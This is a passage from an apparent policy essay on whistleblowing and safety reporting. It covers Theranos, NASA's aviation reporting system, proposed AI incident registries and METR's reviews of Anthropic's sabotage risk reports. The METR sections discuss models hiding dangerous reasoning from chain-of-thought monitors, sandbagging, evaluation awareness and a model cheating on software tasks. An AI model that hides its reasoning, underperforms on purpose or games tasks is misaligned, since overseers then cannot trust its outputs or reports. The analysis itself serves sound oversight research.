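Inspectors had visited the laboratory in December 2013, three months before Shultz wrote to New York. The Verge's *Theranos’ proprietary tech wasn’t vetted by federal inspectors for two years* (2015) reports that a CMS spokesperson later confirmed the inspectors did not examine the company's own technology. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that they toured a section with ordinary commercial instruments. Staff in another section, which the company called Normandy, reportedly had orders not to enter or leave during the visit.

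That sounds like concealment, though other explanations are possible. Inspectors normally skip equipment that a laboratory uses only for research. One experienced inspector told The Verge that he would not check anything on a freezer shelf marked "research". This would excuse the omission if the Edisons had not yet produced results for patients, but Cheung later testified that a patient's sample ran on one in November 2013. The inspectors may also have done a poor job. Theranos maintained that it had briefed CMS on its technology several times and shown the agency validation reports. It also noted in its 2016 statement that CMS had not found that the company hid a laboratory.

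The inspectors missed the Edison, and nobody has officially established why. They had the legal authority to examine any machine used on patients, but this helped little if they did not know the Edison was there or believed it was out of use.

### Cheung's tip and the second inspection

Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, straight from university. Her job included quality control, which means running a sample with a known concentration through a machine to check the result. She estimated that the Edisons failed about one check in four. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, she testified that colleagues often discarded data points until a machine passed, and that the laboratory had no definition of an outlier. She raised the problem with managers and Balwani, who questioned her qualifications. She and Shultz also went to Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary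 of state who sat on the company's board, and he dismissed their concerns too.

She resigned in April 2014. The following year she talked to Carreyrou and, at about the same time, reported the laboratory's problems to CMS.

Cheung hardly needed an expert to tell her that something was wrong. Balwani's lawyers objected that she had given expert opinions without being an expert, but the appeals court disagreed. It borrowed the trial judge's comparison with a toaster, in which anyone whose toasters of one model keep burning the bread can infer that the model has a fault. The court treated Pandori's evidence differently. He had compared results from Theranos devices with results from purchased machines, and testified that "you would need to be an expert to appreciate the differences". An insider might therefore need outside help to interpret only some of the problems seen in the same laboratory.

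The agency's inspectors arrived unannounced in late 2015 and finished their on-site work on 20 November. CMS (2016) called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey". Recertification happens every two years, so inspectors would probably have visited that autumn even if nobody had complained. The complaint could have been Cheung's, the one New York had forwarded in 2014, or both.

The tip can't be credited with everything that followed, because Theranos was under other pressure too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had made its own surprise inspection between 25 August and 16 September. Fortune (2015) reported that the FDA found Theranos was shipping an uncleared blood-collection tube between states and had no documented schedule for internal quality audits until after the inspection began. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October.

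Still, the findings suggest that someone had told the inspectors where to look. The inspectors cited the laboratory for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, a period that includes the months when Shultz and Cheung worked there. Theranos told The Verge that it had stopped using its own technology for all but one test after the FDA's visit in August. Inspectors who only toured the laboratory in November might have found most Edisons idle and overlooked them again. A tip from a former employee can direct an inspection to a particular machine and to records from a period when it was in daily use.

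The most serious finding, however, was in haematology, the study of blood. On 25 January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its failings there put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The failings mainly concerned blood counts and a clotting test called prothrombin time, which doctors use to set doses of some blood-thinning drugs, and much of the equipment involved was commercial. *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reported that, over six months, 81 patients had received haematology results without adequate quality control. Shultz's and Cheung's known complaints were about the Edison. Once on site with access to the records, the inspectors could follow up those complaints and also find a danger that neither insider appears to have reported.

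The legal term "immediate jeopardy" covers violations that have caused, are causing or are likely at any time to cause serious injury or death, according to the definition quoted in The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016). It does not require proof that a particular patient was harmed. Serious haematology failings were rare, and Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports them at 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed.

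### From a finding to a closed laboratory

Shulman's email had not required Theranos to do anything, and the company may not have known about it. The January letter gave Theranos ten days to remove the danger and show how it had corrected each failing. Theranos got an extension and replied on 12 February.

CMS rejected the reply in March, in a letter that listed its failings. Theranos had cited exhibits that were not in the package. It had said that it expected no effect on patients but had not explained how it knew. One log recorded a quality check on a batch of growth medium, used for culturing bacteria, four days before the batch arrived, and a reviewer had later approved the page without noticing the error. The agency proposed sanctions, including banning Holmes from the blood-testing business for at least two years, according to Lagasse of Healthcare Finance News.

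The clearest evidence against the Edison came from the company itself. Theranos hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond to the inspection report. He reviewed the quality-control data for 2014 and 2015 and concluded that the device was unsuitable for clinical use. In its own assessment, Theranos conceded that every result the Edisons had produced might have affected patients, and it voided all of them. Holmes's lawyers later presented the voiding as a voluntary precaution, but the trial judge let the jury hear about it, and the appeals court inferred from this that he considered the decision involuntary. Theranos had held the data all along, and Shultz and Cheung had complained about parts of it two years earlier, but the company analysed all of it only after a regulator's demand.

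Theranos had also stressed in its January statement that none of the findings related to its Arizona laboratory, which by then did over 90% of its tests. That laboratory failed an inspection on 29 September 2016. Five days later, the company announced that it was closing all its clinical laboratories but did not mention the failed inspection (Keown, 2017, *Theranos Shuts Down Last Remaining Blood-Testing Lab After Another Failed Inspection*).

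The inspection had established that Theranos broke laboratory rules, but not that it committed fraud. At Holmes's trial, the judge told jurors that they could use the CMS report only as evidence of her state of mind, and could not convict her merely because she might have violated regulations. Prosecutors needed witnesses and documents to show what she had told investors and that it was false. Holmes admitted, for example, to putting drug companies' logos on reports that she then passed off as those companies' own validation of the technology. The jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts involving patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani on both the investor and patient counts. The two juries heard much the same account of the laboratory, so its failures alone evidently did not establish what either defendant had intended.

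### What it cost the insiders

Shultz's alias seems to have protected him until he complained under his own name. On 11 April 2014 he emailed Holmes to complain that the company had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Balwani replied by belittling his grasp of mathematics and laboratory science, and Shultz resigned the same day. Shultz says that as he was leaving, his mother phoned to tell him Holmes had just warned his grandfather that Shultz would "lose" if he pursued a vendetta.

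Theranos made the legal threats in 2015 while trying to find out who had spoken to the Journal. By Shultz's account in the profile that Daily Messenger reposted, his grandfather asked him to sign a one-page confidentiality agreement, then told him that two of the company's lawyers were waiting upstairs. The lawyers came down with a temporary restraining order, a notice to appear in court and a letter accusing him of leaking trade secrets. He refused to admit he had talked to the newspaper. He and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, and his parents discussed selling their house. For more than a year he communicated with his grandfather mainly through lawyers.

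By then Cheung had moved to a new job, where a man waited outside her office all day to hand her a letter from Theranos's lawyers, according to MassDevice. Dark Daily reported from the trial that Holmes testified Theranos had threatened to sue Cheung only to protect its trade secrets, and acknowledged that Cheung's concerns had proved correct. Staff had good reason to take such threats seriously. In Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, Shultz recalled that the company had once sued a group of former employees and emailed everyone about it.

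Both had already resigned, so Theranos could not fire them. It could still threaten to sue them over trade secrets, and an AI company could do the same to a former employee who knows how it trains its models. A person who only asks a question, without revealing a secret, gives the company much less to sue over.

### Judging without a written rule

Shulman had an easier task than most AI experts would. The rule required laboratories to treat test samples like patients' samples, Shultz said that Theranos did not, and she only had to compare the two. Such an answer is strong evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an official like her says "violation" about 95% of practices that break a rule and only 2% of those that do not. An insider who was 30% sure that a practice broke a rule would be 95% sure after one answer of "violation", compared with 63% after the expert's answer in the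 earlier example. Almost all the remaining doubt would be about whether the insider had the facts right.

Much of frontier AI safety has no such rule. An expert who hears that a company spent two days testing a model for dangerous abilities may think that far too short, but cannot cite a rule that requires more. The insider then has one expert's opinion, but other experts may disagree, and the company can say so.

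Novelty caused difficulties even in laboratory testing. A laboratory passes a proficiency test if its results are close to the average for its peer group, but Theranos argued that the Edison had no peers and that preservatives in the samples could distort its readings. It therefore ran its own blood samples on an Edison and a commercial machine and compared the results, with no outside body involved. It called this method alternative assessment procedures. The Verge (2015) found that the company chose the method itself and that federal regulators simply accepted it. A company spokesman said that no regulator had ever called the procedures wrong. That could be true even though Shulman had called the practice cheating, because she wrote that to an anonymous employee, not to Theranos.

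Theranos eventually made a version of the same argument to CMS, claiming that it had no peer data for one of its Siemens machines, which measured troponin, a marker of heart damage. CMS replied that Theranos should have used the results of all participating laboratories, and by that comparison four of its five values were unacceptable. That comparison was possible because many laboratories measure troponin. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator trying to establish what was normal would have few companies to compare, and all of them might be taking the same shortcut.

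Some questions about AI companies can be judged against a firm standard, such as the law on exit agreements. A safety expert can also compare a described test with what the company has publicly promised. But a promise is a weaker standard than the laboratory rule, because the company wrote it and can usually change it, and a practice that keeps the promise may still be unsafe.

Cheung also knew the concentration of the sample she put into the machine, so she could tell on her own when the result was wrong. Researchers can plant a known flaw in an AI model to see whether a test catches it, but nobody knows in advance how dangerous a new frontier model is. An AI company employee who sees erratic safety results may therefore need an expert's help to judge whether the test is faulty.

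## Aviation: confidential reports read by NASA

Stephanie Shulman, the New York official who answered Shultz's question, worked for an authority that could also investigate Theranos. In American aviation, the experts who read reports and the investigators work for different agencies. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report hazards, including ones they caused, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system and cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which funds the system, can fine people and suspend their licences, but it does not normally learn who sent a report.

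### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in a storm. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning other pilots. Linda Connell, who directed NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) until 2018, recalls in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that the airline, United, had also told the regulator, the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

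The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive some penalties. According to AOPA, it had received no reports after six months. The FAA was asking people to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, and many in aviation already distrusted it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this distrust to a supposedly cooperative FAA study of near-collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s. People who had supplied information believed the agency had manipulated some of it, left some out and not shared the results.

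The pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the one receiving the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, whose researchers already studied human error in flying, to act as an "honest broker". The new system opened in April 1976 and took in 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to an early NASA report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Having NASA receive the reports probably explains much but not all of the difference. The main aviation organisations had also agreed to recommend the system to their members, after the FAA promised to keep the names of airlines and the models of aircraft out of the database.

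### The path of a report

Anyone can submit a report, online or on paper. The top of the form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days to decide how urgent it is.
2. If the report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation able to deal with it.
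3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear something up. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and the analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.
4. NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip to the reporter as proof of submission and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts combine reports of the same event, code the ones they have chosen for closer study and add them to a public database.
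6. NASA destroys the originals.

About 7% of reports reach the public database, by AOPA's count. The published reports often give the location as "ZZZ" instead of naming the airport.

The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

NASA removes identifying details after an expert has read the report, whereas a Third Opinion user has to remove them before any expert sees the question. A NASA analyst can therefore learn the airport, the runway and the instruction that confused the pilot, and does not have to answer a vague question. The drawback is that NASA temporarily knows who the reporter is, so reporters have to trust it. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that sets out the current terms, states that nobody has breached the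 system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, it has very little that a court could order it to hand over.

### The limits of the reporter's protection

A reporter has two protections. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action. The FAA may still learn of the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw it. In that case it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided that

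- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the reporter was unqualified or incompetent,
- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and
- the reporter can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Even then, the FAA can record that a violation took place. The waiver is also only agency policy, because the circular does not have the force of law. People who report a crime or an accident lose both protections, and NASA forwards their reports with their names attached.

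Some pilots have failed to meet the requirement that a violation be "inadvertent". In a ruling published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report but had broken the rule deliberately. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes another case, in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and hears pilots' appeals, decided that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

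Originally, one report extended the waiver to everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also said that one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, answered that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the agency did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. Eisenbraun recounts that the two sides compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who files.

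Aviation groups had warned that people would stop reporting if they lost their immunity. The compromise did not fully test that warning, since reporters kept most of their immunity, but people evidently kept reporting under the narrower waiver. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and 106,087 in 2023. Some of that growth comes from online forms and from airlines that forward their internal reports. Immunity is also not everyone's motive, since according to AOPA about 42% of reports do not involve a broken rule.

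### What pooled reports can show

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of those, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports.

One alert concerned a solar power plant in the Californian desert. When its operators did not need all the heat, they used the plant's mirrors to deflect sunlight into the sky at random, which sent blinding light into cockpits. The FAA had approved the plant. Pilots reported the glare to NASA, which issued the alert, and the complaints also reached the California Energy Commission. The operators eventually repositioned the mirrors, and the complaints died down. The alert may not have been the only pressure on them, but Connell doubts that the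 problem would have come to light without ASRS.

An alert can also be useful when nobody has broken a rule. In 2023 NASA passed on a concern about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the required standards. An inspector with a checklist might well have passed the markings, but the airport also said they could be hard to make out in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

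NASA does not check whether reports are true, but leaves that to whoever receives the alert. When NASA raised a possible charting error in 2023, the FAA compared two of its own charts and confirmed that they disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern. After an alert about ramp procedures at Charlotte airport, the airport concluded that a controller had simply given a crew the wrong instructions. The recipient can also do nothing. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS neither demands nor monitors corrective action, because people might stop reporting if they thought it was taking sides.

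Honest reporters also make mistakes. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. It also advises against using the reports to measure trends or compare how common problems are, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

Suppose, with invented figures, that NASA receives 100 reports about a confusing sign at one airport and 50 about a sign at another. If 10% of the pilots confused by the first sign reported it, and 2% of those confused by the second did, then the first sign confused 1,000 pilots and the second confused 2,500. Both signs would be hazards, as reported, but anyone who ranked them by the number of reports would first fix the one that confused fewer pilots.

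NASA received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994. In a passage quoted in doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, NASA treats such counts as a lower bound on the true number of events.

NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The agency says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight. Bond was much less impressed, and told Congress in 1979 that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the reports identified.

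### Why AI could not simply copy it

| | Third Opinion | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the concern? | Experts recruited for each question | A standing staff of analysts |
| What do they see? | A question without secrets or identifying details | The full account, and at first the reporter's name |
| Can they compare it with similar concerns? | No | Yes, with decades of reports |
| What legal protection comes with it? | None specific to the service | A ban on using reports for enforcement, and a conditional waiver of penalties |
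| What comes out? | A private answer to the insider | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter, but no verdict for the reporter |

ASRS depends on many people doing similar work and meeting the same hazards. If each flight crew that meets a hazard has a 5% chance of reporting it, and 50 crews meet it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and the chance of two or more, enough to suggest a pattern, is 72%. If only three teams at AI companies meet a hazard, those chances fall to 14% and less than 1% at the same reporting rate. With so few companies, removing a company's name from a report would also do little to hide which company it concerned.

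This is less of a problem for AI products already in use. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. The people who run those agents could produce many comparable reports, though these would contain little about what happens inside a frontier company before it releases a model.

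The FAA could encourage pilots to report candidly by promising not to use its existing power over their licences. AI researchers need no licence, and they mostly fear being fired or sued by their employer, which a regulator cannot prevent by waiving its own penalties. A legislature would have to restrict what the employer can do.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. It proposed counting near misses as well as actual harm, as ASRS does.

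### Proposals for an AI version

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (January 2025), a memo from the American advocacy group ARI, proposed a confidential reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like NASA, the institute is not a regulator, and ARI thought this would make people more confident about reporting. ARI wanted the hub to take reports from employees as well as companies.

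In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days if, for example, one of their AI systems broke into someone else's system. They would also report some near misses, preserve records of what the AI system did and, when appropriate, publish a preliminary account within 30 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

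SAFE only partly resembles ASRS, which the alliance presents as its model. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the NASA system as a way to respond to flight accidents, but ASRS does not investigate accidents, and its analysts work from what people tell them. An Nvidia executive compared SAFE's records to an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE's use of preserved records is closer to an NTSB investigation and could establish what an AI system did. But SAFE relies mainly on organisations to report, so an employee who noticed a problem might still need the company's agreement to report it to SAFE.

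Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once filed an ASRS report after briefly entering controlled airspace without clearance. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he objects that SAFE has no central body like NASA. SAFE's draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers". He also wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions, so that non-member developers can learn from them.

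A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that lawmakers would hesitate to give AI companies the immunity that pilots get. He added that controllers can see an aircraft go off course without anyone reporting it, while the public learns of an AI company's failure only when a company discloses it. AI companies therefore also have less incentive to report than pilots, who file partly in case someone else has noticed. Accascina conceded the point but thought a common record would still be better than none. SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

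OpenAI set up its own reporting scheme in September 2026. Any employee can report a case where a model departed from its instructions or safety limits, but the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. An employee worried about those teams' judgement would gain little from the scheme.

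The US government is also designing a reporting process. In October a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how they should do so (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). If the officials who receive those reports can also penalise the companies, the process will resemble the FAA's 1975 scheme more than NASA's.

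## METR's reviews of AI companies' own risk claims

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Like NASA in aviation, it cannot punish anyone. It also cannot demand a company's records, so it examines only companies that agree. These companies have given it access to unreleased models, internal documents and staff in return for promises of confidentiality. Unlike Third Opinion's experts, METR's reviewers learn many secrets, and they have to agree with the company on how much they can publish.

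Companies usually pay their own auditors, which can tempt the auditors to be lenient. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies or from the employees of frontier developers. It earns a little by advising the European AI Office, the EU's regulator for the most capable models. AI companies do give it extensive free use of their models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so no company could close it by withdrawing a fee, though a company could still deny it access.

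Confidentiality also restricts who at METR can check a colleague's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they refer to the model by a codename.

### The October 2025 review of Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Sabotage risk is the risk that one of the company's models would act on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own researchers Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and the other by METR.

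According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of its risk report on 20 August, marked with the passages it planned to remove before publication. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also read a draft of the internal review, samples of raw data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 fell below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic answered further questions in writing and on calls.

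METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a dangerous motive would probably have shown up in the text. METR thought a model could learn during training to act on a bad goal without ever writing it down, much as a person acts on instinct. In that case, the tests Anthropic relied on might miss the goal. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, partly because of its own experience with earlier models.

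An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, in part because Anthropic had revised its report in response. People who read only the published report therefore still benefit from the review.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which covered how the company filters training data, how it trains its models, how model generations differ and how far some internal research had progressed. METR found the redactions small and reasonable, because the details would plausibly have helped competitors and would have told the public little about safety. But it asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted point, the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. In response, the final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the growth in "effective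 compute", a measure that treats better training methods as extra computing power.

So the public knows that the estimate exists and that an outsider found it relevant, but not what it is. METR could not directly verify the estimate, though Anthropic explained how it estimated its compute multipliers. A year later, specialists argued about the same quantity on the unnumbered investor slide, with much less information than METR had.

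A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's review before publication. METR informally understood that the purpose was to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to the review.

### The assurance checklist

METR could not inspect everything at Anthropic. Instead it listed the facts on which its conclusion depended and asked the company to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation. METR calls this an assurance checklist, and had used a similar one with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Among other things, it asked Anthropic to confirm that

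- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities,
- nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, although the company had been monitoring for it,
- the training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought, and
- the company knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential to the assessment and that it had not shared with METR.

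A model penalized for writing "I will cheat here" may learn to stop writing it but keep cheating. Its written reasoning would then look innocent whether or not it was cheating.

A checklist of this kind resembles a threshold question, but here Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, checked whether the conditions held. METR published the conditions without Anthropic's answers, but an Anthropic employee who reads the conditions can still recognise a fact that would undermine the conclusion. METR also asked Anthropic to let its staff see the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

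To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview one person, and found no substantial inconsistency between that person's account and the company's. One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant employees knew an answer to be wrong and would say so, a single interview would have a 20% chance of exposing the error, and ten interviews would have an 89% chance.

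The checklist did lead to one important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject for three of its models. METR had no evidence of its own that the first answer was wrong, but it asked a question precise enough to make the company look again. This works well with a company that is careless or mistaken, but one that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer.

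### What silence from employees shows

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on, such as the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with Opus 4. Anthropic stated that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no sabotage-related reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. METR relays this answer in one sentence in the appendix. It does not describe any attempt to check the answer, and does not cite it as a reason for agreeing with the report.

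Anthropic's answer is narrower than METR's question. An employee who found the risk report misleading, but saw no breach of the policy, might have complained without being counted. Someone who had gone only to a regulator or journalist would not have been counted either, since the company might not know about the complaint. Anthropic may have meant that nobody had complained at all.

Even a complete answer of "none" would need interpreting, because people who know of a problem often keep quiet. How informative the answer is depends on how often they do, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a company's risk report has a 10% chance of concealing a serious problem, which twenty employees would know about. Each decides independently whether to report it, and nobody reports a problem that does not exist.

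If each of the twenty has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance of at least one report is 88%. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 would have the problem, and about 12 of those would have no reports. The 900 companies without the problem would have no reports either. So about 12 of the 912 companies with no reports would have the problem, which means that silence lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to about 1%.

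If each employee has only a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. About 67 of the hundred companies with a problem then produce no report, and the probability of a problem after silence is 67/967, or about 7%, so silence at this company offers little reassurance.

| Who knows, and how they behave | Chance of silence if there is a problem | Chance of a problem after silence |
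|---|---|---|
| Twenty people, each 10% likely to report | 12% | 1% |
| Twenty people, each 2% likely to report | 67% | 7% |
| Three people, each 10% likely to report | 73% | 7% |
| Twenty people, each 10% likely to report, but with a 50% chance that something silences them all | 56% | 6% |

The last row drops the assumption of independence, which is doubtful at a real company. Colleagues have the same managers, hold the same kind of shares and have signed the same contracts, so whatever deters one probably deters the others. They may also share a mistaken belief, for example that the company's tests have already ruled the problem out. Each may assume that someone more senior has reported it. And if nobody wants to be first, a problem Psst's digital safe tries to solve, twenty worried people may be no more likely to produce a report than one.

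If there is a 50% chance that something silences everyone, the probability of a problem stays above 5% even if thousands of employees would know about it.

The company's wording also matters. In the most reassuring case, silence lowered the probability to 1%. In that case, if there is a 30% chance that the company's answer omits the reports it received, an answer of "none" lowers the probability only to about 4%.

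Employees' silence would tell outsiders more if raising concerns were easier. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an update to its policy on reporting noncompliance, which added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Such an inquiry somewhat resembles a question to Third Opinion, except that the employee can describe the facts in full and the company answers. If employees trusted the channel, outsiders would learn more from hearing that no one had made an informal inquiry than that no one had filed a formal complaint.

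### Agreement on the risk, disagreement on the evidence

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was more critical of the reasoning than in its 2025 review.

One objection was that the model might behave well because it recognised that a test was artificial, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. On one set of long software tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though METR did not consider the comparison rigorous. These failures were of low severity, but Anthropic's tests could have missed others too.

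METR also thought that Anthropic had produced very little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that, with three months of improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that, according to the system card, three of the 16 had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them.

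The five employees may have had good reasons to change their answers, such as having misread the question. But METR worried that the follow-up put pressure on them, and it could not tell how much without a description of the follow-up. The five original answers are at least as informative about what insiders think as the final count of zero, because the employees gave them before their employer asked again.

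METR was also more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but it could not have been available before the release.

Much of METR's exchange with Anthropic stayed private. METR sent more than two dozen questions and withdrew or softened several criticisms after answers that readers cannot see. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's real score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

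Anthropic had the right to veto this review but did not use it. After Anthropic's pre-publication check, METR changed only the wording of one minor point, to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review. It published one review of the draft it originally received and another of Anthropic's revision, which had resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original draft. That seems right, since it shows how good the company's case was before an outsider helped to improve it.

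METR (2026) went further in May, in a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. This argument also relied on a staff survey. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and one missing response had been counted as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

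In the autumn, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, summarizes the October review in a heading as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR had reached similar conclusions before. Its repeated agreement is probably sincere. METR depends on Anthropic and so might be reluctant to disagree with it, but in May it wrote that the company's evidence was inadequate. The agreement increasingly rests on METR's own tests and on events after release, and less on the arguments METR was reviewing.

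In November METR contradicted Anthropic more directly. It had spent about 11 weeks analysing the company's internal data and had interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its best guess was that AI's help with research explained much of the change. After reading both the public and private versions of the August risk report, METR wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

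Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves about some of the estimates. The progress may not extend to messier tasks that a computer cannot grade.

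### The Frontier Risk Report on four companies

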